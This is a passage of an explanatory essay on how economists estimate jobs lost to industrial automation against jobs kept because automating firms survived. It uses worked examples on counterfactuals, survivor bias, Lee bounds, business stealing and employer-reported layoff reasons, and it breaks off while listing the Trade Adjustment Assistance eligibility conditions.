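# Jobs Lost to Automation and Jobs Kept Because Automating Firms Survived: How Economists Tell Them Apart

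## What it means to say that automation cost a job

Automation is the use of machines or software to do tasks that people did before. Since the late 1970s, much of the argument about its effect on employment has concerned industrial robots, the programmable arms that weld, paint, lift and assemble in factories. Anyone with a factory's payroll records can count the people who leave after the robots arrive. The number of jobs lost to automation is harder to find because it depends on how many people would have worked at the factory, and at competing firms, without the robots. Nobody can observe that alternative, which economists call the counterfactual.

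Take a factory where 100 people make 1,000 pumps a week. The owner installs robots, cuts 30 jobs and keeps the factory open. A smaller rival without robots, where 25 people make 250 pumps a week, closes the same year.

A worker who lost one of those jobs will say that automation eliminated 30, assuming that the factory would otherwise have kept employing 100 people. The manager may answer that the robots saved 70 jobs, because the factory would otherwise have closed. The rival's former staff can add their own 25 jobs to the losses, because they believe their customers left for the cheaper pumps and would otherwise have stayed. All three accept the same payroll figures (70 jobs today at one factory, none at the other) and disagree only about what would have happened without the robots. The table works through four possibilities, assuming that without robots every ten pumps a week require one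 worker.

| What would have happened without robots | Jobs there would have been (factory + rival) | Effect on the factory | Effect on both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both carry on as before | 100 + 25 | −30 | −55 |
| The factory closes and the rival takes all its orders | 0 + 125 | +70 | −55 |
| The factory closes, imports take its orders, the rival carries on | 0 + 25 | +70 | +45 |
| Imports close both | 0 + 0 | +70 | +70 |

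In the second row, the manager is right that the robots saved the factory, but the two firms together employ 55 fewer people than they would have without the robots. The third row differs only in who would have gained the factory's customers.

### How robots remove jobs and add them

If the robots halve the labour that goes into each pump, 50 people could make the original 1,000. This fall of 50 jobs is the displacement effect, the drop in labour needed because machines take over tasks that people did. But the pumps now cost less to make. If the owner cuts the price by 20 per cent and sells 40 per cent more, the factory needs 70 people to make 1,400 pumps. Those 20 extra jobs are the productivity effect, the rise in labour needed because lower costs let a firm sell and produce more. The 30 jobs cut are the difference between the two effects.

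The size of the productivity effect depends on how strongly buyers respond to the price. The usual measure is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that goes with a one per cent change in another. In the example, each one per cent cut in price raises sales by two per cent, so the elasticity is two (economists would write minus two, because price and sales move in opposite directions). If the elasticity were five, the full price cut in the example would double sales to 2,000 pumps, and the factory would need all 100 workers again.

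Some of those sales come at other firms' expense. Of the 400 extra pumps, 250 could be ones the rival used to make. Economists use the term "business stealing" for the sales and jobs that an automating firm gains from its rivals, at home or abroad. The International Federation of Robotics, the robot makers' trade body, argues in its position paper *The Impact of Robots* (2026) that robots create jobs, but it concedes that their spread could harm wages and employment prospects at rival companies that don't adopt them. The paper also lists a third force, the new tasks that automation brings, such as programming and maintaining the machines.

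Adoption is a firm's observed use or purchase of a technology. Exposure measures how far a technology could affect a job, industry or region, whether or not anyone there uses it. A welder's job may be highly exposed to robots even in a workshop that will never buy one because it produces too little to recover the cost. The same position paper criticises job forecasts for assuming that firms will find whatever is technically feasible worth paying for. The objection is sound, although the federation has an interest in calming fears about robots.

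### Workers, firms, industries and economies

Much of the disagreement about automation comes from people answering different questions. One is what happens to the workers whom machines replace. They may find similar work within weeks, take a pay cut, or never work again, and we can't tell which from the factory's headcount, even if it grows. The International Federation of Robotics cites research in which new hires rose by 24 per cent in the year that plants brought in robots, with the growth concentrated among engineers, technicians and managers. A welder replaced at such a plant has still lost a job, even if the plant employs more people by the end of the year.

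The effect on the firm covers its total employment, which falls to zero if it closes. The number of jobs lost or kept depends on whether the firm would survive with or without the machines, survives only because of them, or closes because the investment failed.

A count of jobs across a whole industry has to include gains and losses at rival firms, so it matters which country those rivals are in. If the pump factory takes its extra customers from a firm in the next town, the country's pump industry may lose jobs even as the factory adds them. If it takes them from a firm overseas, the national industry gains jobs and the losses don't appear in the national statistics. For this reason, debates about robots often draw on trade research.

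Automation in pump making also affects jobs outside the pump industry. Customers who pay less for pumps have more to spend on other things, and robot suppliers hire staff. But shops near the closed rival lose business, and its former workers compete with others for vacancies. The net effect on jobs across the whole economy could be positive or negative, and it may differ between the first year and the tenth.

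Automation can therefore be good at one level and bad at another, so a finding about one level doesn't necessarily hold for the others. In the table's second row, the robots are bad for the 30 people replaced, good for the firm and bad for the industry, while their effect on the economy is still undetermined.

### How economists estimate the missing alternative

The most common method, difference-in-differences, compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in an unaffected or later-affected group. Suppose average employment falls from 100 to 90 in factories that bought robots, and from 100 to 80 in similar factories that did not. The estimate is (90 − 100) − (80 − 100), or 10 jobs kept per factory, even though the automating factories shrank. The method assumes that employment in both groups would have changed by the same amount had nobody bought robots. Researchers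 check whether the two groups moved together before the purchase, but that can't rule out something that happened at the same time as the purchase, such as a large new order that led a firm to buy robots and hire people at once. Business stealing can also bias the estimate. If the pump factory, where employment fell 30 per cent, is compared with its rival, which lost all its jobs, the estimated effect of the robots is a gain of 70 percentage points. That is correct if the pump factory would also have lost all its jobs without robots, but if the robots caused the rival's collapse, the estimate wrongly counts the rival's job losses as a benefit of automation.

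An instrument is a source of variation that affects whether firms automate but has no other effect on jobs. A lottery for cheap robots would be ideal, because winners and losers would differ only by luck. A Cato Institute research brief by Philippe Aghion, Céline Antonin, Simon Bunel and Xavier Jaravel describes an attempt to approximate such a lottery for French manufacturing between 1994 and 2015. Firms that imported their equipment each already had their own foreign suppliers, so when a supplier became more productive, its existing customers got a better deal on machines than firms that bought elsewhere. The economists could not observe machine prices adjusted for quality, so they inferred suppliers' progress from changes in their market shares. This is a shift-share instrument because it combines outside shocks with each firm's earlier exposure to them. If a firm bought 60 per cent of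 its machines from a supplier whose measure of progress rose by 10 per cent, and the rest from one whose measure did not change, its instrument would be 0.6 × 10, or 6 per cent. The design fails if the shock affects jobs in another way, for example because the same supplier also equips the firm's competitors. It also covers only firms that import machinery, which may not be typical.

### Robots as job savers and job destroyers

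One of the two broad claims in the debate is that automation protects jobs by keeping firms competitive. Its supporters can accept that machines replace people, but they argue that a firm with higher costs than its competitors will shrink, move or close, so a smaller workforce in a surviving factory is better than the realistic alternative. The claim is most plausible when the competitors are foreign, because the customers a firm keeps are then less likely to come at the expense of other domestic firms.

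The opposing claim is that automation destroys more jobs than it protects. This can be true even if automation saved some factories, but only if enough automating firms would have survived anyway, or grew by taking customers from domestic competitors, for the jobs lost to outnumber those saved and any created elsewhere combined. The two sides therefore disagree about how many firms were really in danger of closing and whose customers the automating firms took.

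Companies have made the first claim for more than four decades, often while selling the machines. In a February 1981 *Christian Science Monitor* article, excerpted on a UNC Charlotte teaching page, the head of General Motors' robotics department, Richard Beecher, admitted that jobs would be lost. He argued, however, that there would be "no jobs for any of us unless we use the technology", because competitors would drive the company out of the market.

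In *Making America competitive again* (Lane, 1982), an interview in General Electric's company magazine, James A. Baker, the executive in charge of its technical systems businesses, said that American businesses could "automate, emigrate or evaporate". The slogan implies that without automation, production would move abroad or end. Baker named steel and cars among the industries that would die unless they became more productive, and described the alternative as "closed factories, no jobs and a dying America". But he also expected that employment in those industries would probably never return to its level of a decade earlier, and thought it wishful to promise that no worker would lose a job. Baker was also promoting his company's products. General Electric had spent over $500 million in less than eighteen months on widening its range of automation products, and hoped for a large share of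 a market that he thought could reach $30 billion a year by 1991.

In 1987 the Chicago Fed, a regional arm of the US central bank, named fear of foreign competition as one reason robot sales had risen so quickly around 1980. The fear also put unions in an awkward position. "I don't want to give GM the impression we're against robots," one union figure said in the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Fear and Loathing in the Electronic Workplace*, an account of labour leaders whose industries were losing ground to imports.

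By 2004 the alternative to automating was outsourcing to China. Quartz traced that year's best-known campaign, "Save Your Factory" by the large robot maker Fanuc, to a trade show where Fanuc gave a seminar on automation to a nearly empty room while a session on outsourcing to China, in the same time slot, was full. The press release, The Auto Channel's *FANUC Robotics America Sponsors 'Save Your Factory' Initiative* (2004), gave an example in which labour and materials for a hand-welded part might cost 84 cents in North America and 30 cents in China, but robotic welding could match the Chinese part once the buyer had paid for shipping and duties. The figures came from Lincoln Electric, a partner in the campaign. They show how a robot could change a decision about where to produce, but not how many owners faced a choice close enough for a robot to change it.

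A later campaign, "Why I Automate", relied on the success story of Marlin Steel, a maker of steel baskets. According to Robohub's *Protecting jobs by adding robots* (2014), the company had automated its wire bending and was selling as far away as China. Such a video would be unlikely to feature a firm that bought robots and went bankrupt. By 2017, the choice between robots and relocation had also become less clear. Quartz reported that year that most large American manufacturers were doing some of both, and that Chinese factories had bought 68,000 industrial robots in 2015, more than all of Europe. Once competitors automate too, buying a robot may only help a firm keep up with them.

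Economists with no stake in selling robots also support the first claim. Aghion's team found that employment rose in French firms after they automated, and concluded in the Cato Institute brief that efforts to curb automation at home "may be self-defeating because of foreign competition".

The second claim has as long a history. In the *Monitor* article of 1981, unions warned that "tens of thousands of jobs will disappear". Later that year, a machinist and union officer at a General Electric plant published a piece titled *Guess Who's Stealing Your Dinner* (Emspak 1981). The best-known research supporting the claim is by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who estimated that robots had reduced employment and wages in the United States.

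The robot industry's reply to that work lacks a counterfactual. In *Post COVID 19 economy robots create jobs*, the International Federation of Robotics pointed out that employment in the American car industry, the largest user of robots, rose by 22 per cent between 2013 and 2018, from 824,400 to 1,005,000, and said this contradicted Acemoglu's conclusions. But Acemoglu's data covered an earlier period, 1990 to 2007, and concerned blue-collar communities rather than a single industry. The rise in car jobs also doesn't show how many people carmakers would have employed with fewer robots, which could be more or fewer than 1,005,000.

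Both claims came up again in 2026 at Hyundai Motor. The South Korean carmaker plans to use Atlas humanoid robots at its plant in the US state of Georgia from 2028, and later at other factories. In January its union predicted "a huge employment shock", according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor union warns against humanoid robot deployment* (2026), while the company replied that the robots would mainly do repetitive and dangerous work. The union's letter to members, quoted in Reuters' *Hyundai Motor's Korean union warns of humanoid robot plan* (2026), said that "not a single robot" would enter the workplace without its agreement. By June more than 86 per cent of the roughly 40,000 members had voted to strike, with guaranteed employment among their demands. Management, for its part, had evidence that the company was in danger. Lee (2026) reports in *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike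 against Atlas robot deployment* that first-quarter operating profit had fallen by 30.8 per cent under American tariffs and that Chinese carmakers were gaining ground.

Hyundai and its union reached a tentative deal on 25 August. Hyundai said both sides now regarded robotics and AI as essential to the company's "future competitiveness and survival" (Yonhap, *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal*, 2026). According to Lee (2026), in *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production*, the deal also provided for 500 new technical workers on Hyundai's Korean production lines over two years, to ease fears of job losses. The Georgia deployment was still two years away, so the union and the company were both relying on forecasts.

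## Splitting the effect into jobs cut, jobs kept and jobs taken from rivals

To calculate how automation affects jobs at a firm such as Hyundai, an economist would need four facts: whether the firm stays open if it automates, whether it stays open if it doesn't, and how many people it employs in each case. Statisticians call these potential outcomes. Because a firm either automates or doesn't, economists can observe only two of the four.

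Firms fall into four groups, depending on whether they would survive if they automated and whether they would survive if they didn't. An always-surviving firm stays open either way. A firm saved by automation stays open only if it automates. A firm closed by automation stays open only if it doesn't automate; it might, for example, fail because it borrowed heavily for robots that never worked properly. The remaining firms close whether or not they automate.

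### A hundred invented firms

We can compare what happens to 100 hypothetical firms if they all automate with what happens if none does. Any firm that stays open employs 80 people if it automates and 100 if it doesn't. We assume for now that no firm is affected by what the others do.

| Group | Firms | Jobs per firm with automation | Jobs per firm without | Effect on jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always surviving | 55 | 80 | 100 | −1,100 |
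| Saved by automation | 20 | 80 | 0 | +1,600 |
| Closed by automation | 5 | 0 | 100 | −500 |
| Closing either way | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All firms | 100 | | | 0 |

In symbols, let Y(1) be a firm's employment if it automates and Y(0) its employment if it doesn't, with zero for a closed firm. The net effect is the sum of Y(1) − Y(0) over all firms. Sorting the firms into groups turns this into

net effect = N(always) × [average Y(1) − average Y(0)] + N(saved) × average Y(1) − N(closed) × average Y(0),

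where N is the number of firms in a group and each average covers only that group. Firms that close either way add nothing. In the example the sum is 55 × (80 − 100) + 20 × 80 − 5 × 100, which is zero. Someone who believes that automation destroys jobs can point to the 1,600 that disappeared, someone who believes that it protects them can point to the 1,600 that remained, and both have counted correctly.

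Now suppose a researcher has data only on firms that stayed open throughout the study. The automated firms employ 80 people each and the others 100, so the researcher reports that automation cut employment by 20 per cent. That figure is right for the always-surviving firms in this example, but total employment didn't fall. The sample leaves out the firms that closed, 25 if every firm automates and 40 if none does. Error from studying only survivors is called survivor bias.

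Closures account for too many lost jobs to ignore. Davis and Haltiwanger (1990), in *Gross Job Creation and Destruction*, followed about 160,000 American factories between 1972 and 1986 and counted the jobs lost each year at those that shrank or shut. Factories that shut accounted for 25 per cent of the total. A sample limited to surviving factories would have missed those losses, whatever the reason for the closures.

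### Why nobody can tell which firm belongs to which group

Medical statisticians faced this problem before economists studying robots did. In the early 1990s, Donald Rubin advised the drug company Amgen on a treatment for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. The trial was meant to compare patients' breathing capacity after two years, but many patients did not live that long. In 2002, Rubin and Constantine Frangakis published a general approach to such cases called principal stratification, which groups people by what would happen to them under each treatment rather than by what happened under the one they received. James Robins had proposed in 1986 to estimate the effect on people who would survive under either treatment, according to *Identification and Estimation of Causal Effects with Outcomes Truncated by Death* (2016).

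Zhang and Rubin (2003), in *Estimation of Causal Effects via Principal Stratification*, objected to treating outcomes "truncated by death" as missing data, because a dead patient has no quality of life to record. Similarly, a closed firm has no average wage or output per worker, so the effect of automation on wages or productivity within firms makes sense only for always-surviving firms. Employment is still defined when a firm closes, because the firm then employs zero people. Economists can therefore define the effect on total jobs without knowing anything about the groups, but they need the groups to say how many jobs automation cut and how many it kept.

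Comparing survivors can even reverse the apparent sign of an effect. *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification* (Rubin, 2006) describes a hypothetical drug that raises quality of life from 700 to 900 points among the fifth of patients who would survive with or without it. Yet the treated survivors average 700 points and the untreated survivors 750, so the drug appears to do harm. The averages mislead because two-thirds of the treated survivors are frail patients, averaging 600 points, whom the drug kept alive, while half of the untreated survivors are healthier patients whom the drug would have killed.

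Something similar happens among the 100 firms if those that automation saves are smaller. Suppose that, with automation, the 55 always-surviving firms employ 88 people each and the 20 saved firms employ 58 each. The average across all 75 survivors is still 80, so comparing survivors still shows a fall of 20 workers per firm. But the always-surviving firms cut only 12 jobs each. The other eight in the measured fall come from including weak firms that would have closed without robots and dropped out of the sample.

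A perfect experiment would not solve the problem. Suppose a government gives robots by lottery to 100 firms and withholds them from 100 others just like them, and after five years 75 of the winners and 60 of the losers are still open. An open winner may be an always-surviving firm or a saved one, and an open loser may be an always-surviving firm or one that robots would have closed. *Identification multiplicity across study designs* (2026) makes the general point that random assignment reveals the survival rate under each treatment but not how many individuals would survive under both treatments, only one or neither. The table below shows three populations of firms that would all produce the same lottery results, with 80 jobs at every automated survivor and 100 at every other survivor.

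| Always surviving | Saved by automation | Closed by automation | Closing either way | Jobs cut at always-surviving firms | Jobs kept at saved firms | Jobs lost at closed firms | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 15 | 0 | 25 | −1,200 | +1,200 | 0 | 0 |
| 55 | 20 | 5 | 20 | −1,100 | +1,600 | −500 | 0 |
| 35 | 40 | 25 | 0 | −700 | +3,200 | −2,500 | 0 |

The lottery is enough to measure the net effect, which is zero in every row, but the number of jobs that robots kept by preventing closures could still be anywhere between 1,200 and 3,200. Any single figure for those jobs depends on an assumption about the groups, however good the data.

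Information from before the firms automated can help. In a second version of the drug example, Rubin supposed that doctors had measured each patient's quality of life at the start, and that the four groups had started at clearly different levels. Each patient's group could then be identified from the starting score, and the true gain of 200 points could be calculated. Firms' debts, profit margins and order books in the year before they automated might serve the same purpose, although no real measure is likely to separate the groups so clearly. Profits from later years don't help in the same way, because automation may have changed them.

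A factory's group also depends on when the researcher checks whether it survived. *Characterizing Survivor Principal Strata Over Time* (2026) points out that the set of people who would survive either way can change during a study, so estimates for different years describe different people. A factory that would have closed in its third year without robots, but closes in its eighth with them, counts as saved at year five and as closing either way at year ten. Neither count alone would show that the robots kept 80 jobs for five years.

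### Lee's bounds

Even if economists can't tell which surviving firms automation saved, they can still ask how much difference the answer could make. The labour economist David Lee worked out a way to do this in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* (2008), which studies the Job Corps, an American training programme for disadvantaged people aged 16 to 24. In the mid-1990s the US Department of Labor funded an experiment that kept a randomly chosen group of applicants out of the programme for three years. Lee wanted to know whether the training raised hourly wages, but people without a job have no wage, and the programme itself had changed who had a job.

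The method also works for firms if we change the example slightly. Suppose the five firms closed by automation would instead survive it. The example then has 60 always-surviving firms, 20 saved firms and 20 that close either way, so 80 firms survive with automation and 60 without. Suppose also that half of the 80 automated survivors employ 60 people and half employ 100, which keeps the average at 80. Every survivor without automation employs 100.

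If automation closes no firm, all 60 firms that survive without it must be always-surviving. The 80 automated survivors consist of 60 firms of the same kind and 20 that automation saved. Saved firms therefore make up a quarter of the automated survivors:

(80 − 60) / 80 = 0.25.

Nobody knows which quarter of the firms were saved, so Lee's procedure calculates the average for the two extreme cases. If the saved firms are the 20 smallest, removing them leaves 20 firms with 60 workers and 40 with 100, an average of 86.7. If they are the 20 largest, 40 firms with 60 workers and 20 with 100 remain, an average of 73.3. Always-surviving firms employ 100 workers without robots, so robots reduce their employment by between 13.3 and 26.7 workers per firm. Lee proved that no narrower range is possible without further assumptions or data.

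The same reasoning limits how many jobs automation could have kept by preventing closures. The 20 saved firms employ between 60 and 100 people each, so the total is between 1,200 and 2,000. Since the net effect is a gain of 400 jobs, always-surviving firms cut 800 jobs if the total is 1,200 and 1,600 if it is 2,000.

Four years after the Job Corps experiment began, more than 40 per cent of the participants had no job. Filling in their missing wages with extreme values put the programme's effect on wages anywhere between −75 and +80 per cent. Lee's bounds were much narrower. After allowing for sampling error, they ruled out a fall of more than 3.7 per cent or a rise of more than 11.2 per cent.

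This precision depends on monotonicity, which here means the assumption that automation never closes a firm that would otherwise have survived. The bounds also work if automation never saves a firm, but then the economist trims the other group. They aren't valid if automation saves some firms and closes others, and comparing survival rates can't show whether this happens. If robots save 20 firms and close 20 others, the survival rate is the same with and without them. An economist who assumed monotonicity would then trim nothing and treat two different sets of survivors as the same firms.

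Assuming monotonicity, meaning that treatment never causes a death, can produce badly wrong estimates. Rubin's imaginary drug saves some patients and kills others. Its true effect on quality of life is +200, but the estimate under monotonicity lies between −150 and 0. For a trial of remote care for older people, *Uncovering treatment effect heterogeneity in pragmatic gerontology trials* defends the assumption as plausible because the service aims to improve well-being. The assumption is harder to defend for a large investment that a firm may finance with debt. A factory that installs robots just before its main customer cancels an order may go bankrupt because it cannot make the loan repayments.

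Monotonicity failed even in Lee's own case. Semenova (2020), in *Generalized Lee Bounds*, found that the Job Corps had raised some participants' chances of employment and lowered those of others, and developed bounds that let the direction of the effect vary with people's observed characteristics. The corrected effect on wages after 90 weeks was between 4.0 and 4.6 per cent, close to Lee's result, so the mistaken assumption made little difference here. Applied to firms, this version could allow for robots helping large exporters survive and causing small firms with heavy debts to close. It still requires all firms with the same recorded characteristics to respond in the same direction, but two factories with identical accounts may respond differently if only one has an engineer who can get the robots to work. *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* (2023) relaxes the assumption further, arguing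 that even this version may be too strict.

Economists can also drop the monotonicity assumption and accept a wider range. Lee describes how to do this with bounds that Zhang and Rubin derived, which work only if the two survival rates add up to more than 100 per cent. In the example they add up to 140 per cent. Only 20 automated firms closed, so automation can have closed at most 20 of the 60 firms that survive without it. At least 40 firms are therefore always-surviving, and they make up at least half of the automated survivors. They could be the 40 that employ 60 people each or the 40 that employ 100 each. The effect could therefore be anywhere between −40 and 0 workers per firm, so economists can no longer conclude from the data that always-surviving firms cut any jobs.

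All of these bounds also assume that firms that automate resemble those that don't, as they would if robots were assigned by lottery. But firms choose whether to buy robots, so the two groups may differ in ways that trimming can't correct.

### What happens to closed firms in the arithmetic

Researchers can accidentally limit their sample to surviving firms. Economists usually analyse the logarithm of employment because a small difference in logarithms is close to a percentage change, which lets them compare a workshop of ten people with a carmaker of 10,000. A firm that closes has zero employment, and zero has no logarithm, so the software drops the firm from the calculation even if the dataset began with every firm in the country.

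Researchers often add one to every firm's employment before taking the logarithm, so that a closed firm has a value of log(1), which is zero, and stays in the data. Chen and Roth (2022) showed in *Logs with zeros?* that the results then depend on the units of measurement. If a treatment changes how many outcomes are zero, a researcher can obtain an effect of any size by changing the units.

The original 100 firms, where automation has no net effect on jobs, illustrate the problem. With automation, the average of log(1 + employment) is 0.75 × log(81), or 3.30. Without it, the average is 0.60 × log(101), or 2.77. The difference of 0.53 looks like a gain of about 53 per cent. Measuring labour in hours, at 2,000 a year for each worker, raises the difference to 1.66, which looks like a gain of 166 per cent, although nothing about the firms has changed. This happens because the percentage change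 from zero to 80 workers is undefined, so the formula substitutes a number that grows when the same 80 workers are counted as 160,000 hours.

This problem affects published research. Chen and Roth looked for recent articles in the *American Economic Review*, a leading economics journal, that had used a closely related transformation, and were able to rerun the analysis in ten. In five of the ten, multiplying the outcome by 100, as if converting dollars to cents, changed the estimate by more than 100 per cent. One of the five was an experiment in South Africa that gave job seekers certificates of their test results, where the estimate rose from 0.20 to 0.45.

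Chen and Roth also proved that when outcomes can be zero, no measure can simultaneously average the effects on individual firms, stay the same when the units change, and be determined by the experimental data alone. A researcher has to give up one of these properties, and which one depends on the question. For total jobs, the natural choice is to compare average employment across all firms, counting closed ones as zero, and express the difference as a percentage. In the example both averages are 60, so the effect is zero per cent whether employment is measured in workers or hours. A researcher more interested in how automation works can report the effect on survival, a rise from 60 to 75 per cent, separately from Lee's bounds on the effect at always-surviving firms.

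Economists who study job creation often use another measure, the symmetric growth rate associated with Steven Davis, John Haltiwanger and Scott Schuh. It divides the change in employment by the average of employment at the start and end:

g = (E₁ − E₀) / [(E₀ + E₁) / 2].

A firm that shrinks from 100 workers to 80 has a growth rate of −0.22, which is the change of −20 divided by the average size of 90. This is almost the same as the change in logarithms. A new firm has a rate of +2. A firm that closes has a rate of −2 whatever its size, so closed firms can stay in the data.

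A simple average of firms' growth rates can suggest that automation helped even when total employment is the same with or without it. If all 100 firms start with 100 workers, the average is −0.67 with automation and −0.80 without. The averages differ because a closure counts nine times as much as a cut from 100 workers to 80 (−2 against −0.22) but removes only five times as many jobs. Haltiwanger, Jarmin and Miranda (2010), in *Who Creates Jobs?*, avoid this by weighting each workplace's growth rate by the average of its employment at the start and end. With those weights, the average in the example is −0.5 in both cases.

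None of these measures helps if the data include closures that never happened. When one company buys another, the old firm's identification number may vanish even though its staff still work there. Haltiwanger and his colleagues give the example of a firm with a single workplace that changes owner while its employment grows by 18 per cent. A careless calculation would show one firm closing, with a growth rate of −2, and another opening, with a rate of +2. To avoid this error, Haltiwanger and his colleagues count a firm as closed only when all of its workplaces have shut. This matters for research on robots because a firm that has just modernised may well attract buyers, and a false closure would make it look as if the robots had caused the firm to fail.

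### When customers would have gone to a rival

The analysis so far assumes that what happens to each firm depends only on its own decision to automate. Rubin calls this the stable-unit-treatment-value assumption and remarks that it is very commonly made. It is reasonable for most drug trials, where one patient's pill doesn't affect another patient. Business stealing violates the assumption because one firm's robots change employment at another, which statisticians call interference.

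Because of interference, automation may not have saved all 1,600 jobs at the 20 saved firms for the country. As with the pump factory, it did so only if the firms' customers would otherwise have bought imports. If some would have bought from domestic rivals, automation partly moved jobs from one domestic firm to another. The same correction applies to the 500 jobs at firms that automation closed, because some of their customers also went to rivals.

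The size of the correction depends on how many workers the rivals would have needed. Suppose rivals without robots need 100 workers to make what a saved firm makes with 80. They would then need 2,000 workers to make what the saved firms make with 1,600. If a share d of the saved firms' sales would have gone to these domestic rivals, the effect on domestic jobs is 1,600 − 2,000 × d, which is positive only if d is below 80 per cent. Economists can't work out d by studying the saved firms alone, so those working on France have also calculated what rivals lost.

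Interference also undermines the sorting of firms into groups. Suppose firms A and B split a market equally and employ 100 people each. Robots cut the labour needed for the same output by a fifth, and total sales stay the same throughout. If only one firm automates, it undercuts the other and takes the whole market.

| Who automates | Jobs at A | Jobs at B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 100 | 200 |
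| A only | 160 | 0 | 160 |
| B only | 0 | 160 | 160 |
| Both | 80 | 80 | 160 |

As long as A has no robots, B is an always-surviving firm. Once A buys robots, B survives only if it automates too, so B becomes a firm saved by automation even though nothing about B itself has changed. If B were too small to afford robots, A's purchase would make B a firm that closes either way, and a study of B's own choices would attribute none of its lost jobs to automation.

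The two firms would have 200 jobs between them if neither had automated, but they have 160 when both do. Each manager can still truthfully say that the robots saved 80 jobs, because the firm would have closed if it alone had gone without them. These claims add up to 160 jobs saved, even though 40 were lost, because each firm's robots protected it from the other firm's robots. A lottery that gave robots only to A would be just as misleading, because it would show 160 jobs at A and none at the other firm, when the two together had lost 40.

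To account for jobs taken from rivals, researchers can compare whole industries or regions instead of firms, so that each unit includes both the firms that gain business and the firms that lose it. They can also design studies that allow for one firm's automation affecting other firms. In *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?*, Agyekum (2026) designs a study of AI in Canadian firms and hypothesizes that adopters' gains partly reflect business taken from less exposed rivals, which would make the industry's gain smaller than the adopters' gain. The method has so far been run only on simulated firms, so it offers no estimate of how much business adopters take from rivals.

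### When either of two causes would have closed the plant

Competition from an automated rival is seldom the only threat to a factory. Suppose that a plant with 100 workers closes after losing customers to both an automated domestic competitor and cheap imports, and that either loss alone would have closed it. Philosophers and lawyers call such an outcome overdetermined.

If the competitor had not automated, imports would still have closed the plant, and if there had been no imports, the competitor's robots would still have closed it. By this test neither destroyed any jobs, so the two effects add up to zero even though 100 people are out of work. If the economist instead starts from a world with neither threat and adds one at a time, robots alone destroy 100 jobs, and so do imports alone. Each cause then accounts for 100 per cent of the loss, and the shares add up to 200 per cent.

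The pattern reverses if the plant could have survived either the robots or the imports, but not both. Removing either one would then have saved all 100 jobs, so the two effects again add up to 200 per cent. Adding either one alone would have eliminated no jobs. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, and the totals differ from 100 per cent because the effect of one cause depends on whether the other is present.

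One way to make the shares add up is the Shapley value from game theory, which averages each cause's effect over every order in which the causes could have arrived. Here it would assign 50 jobs to robots and 50 to imports. This is a reasonable way to divide responsibility, but the plant doesn't lose exactly 50 jobs in any scenario. Published tables that split job losses by cause into shares adding up to 100 per cent depend on some rule of this kind, even if the rule isn't stated.

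The useful figure for a policy decision depends on what else would stay the same. At the plant where either robots or imports were enough to eliminate all 100 jobs, restricting only robots would have saved none of them, while restricting both would have saved them all, at least until something else threatened the plant.

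## Employers' stated reasons and accounting shares

The simplest way to find out why a job disappeared is to ask the employer who cut it. Another way is to use national figures for output, trade and employment to calculate how many lost jobs to attribute to each cause. Newspapers and politicians like these methods because they produce a single number for jobs lost to automation. But an employer's answer describes what happened at one firm and the calculation describes what changed in an industry, so neither measures how many people would have had jobs without the machines.

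### What employers told the US government

The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics once ran a programme, Mass Layoff Statistics, through which state agencies systematically asked employers why they had laid workers off. According to the bureau, an agency contacted a private employer whenever at least 50 of its workers claimed unemployment insurance within five weeks. If the layoffs lasted more than 30 days, the agency asked how many people had lost their jobs and why.

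The last annual report, the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Extended Mass Layoffs in 2012* (2013), covers 6,500 layoffs and 1,257,212 workers. These are some of the reasons employers gave.

| Stated reason | Workers laid off in 2012 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Contract completed | 357,518 | 28.4% |
| End of seasonal work | 320,524 | 25.5% |
| Employer refused to answer or did not know | 198,255 | 15.8% |
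| Weak demand | 73,880 | 5.9% |
| Reorganisation or restructuring | 44,088 | 3.5% |
| Cost cutting | 32,017 | 2.5% |
| Bankruptcy | 28,971 | 2.3% |
| Automation or technological advances | 1,613 | 0.1% |

Employers attributed only ten of the 6,500 layoffs to automation. They rarely blamed imports either. The bureau withheld the 2012 figure for import competition under its disclosure rules, but in 2011 employers blamed imports for five layoffs and 1,214 lost jobs. Employers cited automation or imports for about one in every 480 workers laid off that year.

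Automation and imports may have caused more layoffs than these counts show. The employers who refused to answer or didn't know laid off more than 120 times as many people as those who named automation. The categories also overlap, although the bureau counted each layoff under only one of them. An owner who installs robots to compete with cheap imports could truthfully answer "automation", "import competition" or "cost cutting". *Improvements to Mass Layoff Economic Reasons* explains that the bureau didn't add "cost cutting" to the list until 2007, along with domestic competition and two other reasons, so the same layoff could have appeared under different headings in 2006 and 2008.

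The threshold of 50 workers excludes many layoffs, including those at the pump factory that cut 30 jobs and the rival that closed with 25. The Congressional Research Service (2008) warned that the series probably understated layoffs linked to moving work abroad, particularly among white-collar workers in services. In the layoffs that the series did cover, employers who relocated work mostly moved it to another of their own sites in the United States.

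Suppose the pump factory and its rival are ten times larger, so that the survey counts both. The factory reports 300 layoffs due to automation. The rival, which has no robots, closes and attributes its 250 job losses to weak demand or financial difficulty. The survey would therefore show 300 jobs lost to automation. If both firms would otherwise have carried on as before, automation eliminated 550 jobs. If imports would otherwise have closed both, automation saved the 700 jobs that remain at the factory.

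The manager of a firm that did not automate may see orders fall and the bank refuse a loan without ever learning that the customers left for a competitor with robots. If the firm closes, there is therefore almost no chance that the employer will attribute the closure to "automation", even if automation caused it. In 2012, permanent closures of workplaces accounted for 121,972 of the lost jobs. Employers attributed all but about 15,000 of these to financial problems, business demand or organisational changes. Those answers don't show how many of the closures, if any, were caused by competitors' automation.

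The survey also misses layoffs that robots prevented, because employers report only the layoffs that happened. The programme ended in 2013, when the bureau had to cut more than $30 million from its budget.

### A legal test for jobs lost to imports

Another American programme, Trade Adjustment Assistance, was created under the Trade Act of 1974 and paid for retraining and income support for workers who had lost their jobs to foreign trade. To decide who qualified, government investigators had to judge whether trade was responsible rather than just record the employer's answer.

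Two or more workers, their union, their employer or a local employment office could file a petition. For a claim based on imports, the regulations in the U.S. Department of Labor's *Title 20* set four conditions:

1. A significant number or proportion of the workers had lost their jobs, or faced losing them, in the year before the petition.
2. The firm's sales or production had fallen during that year.
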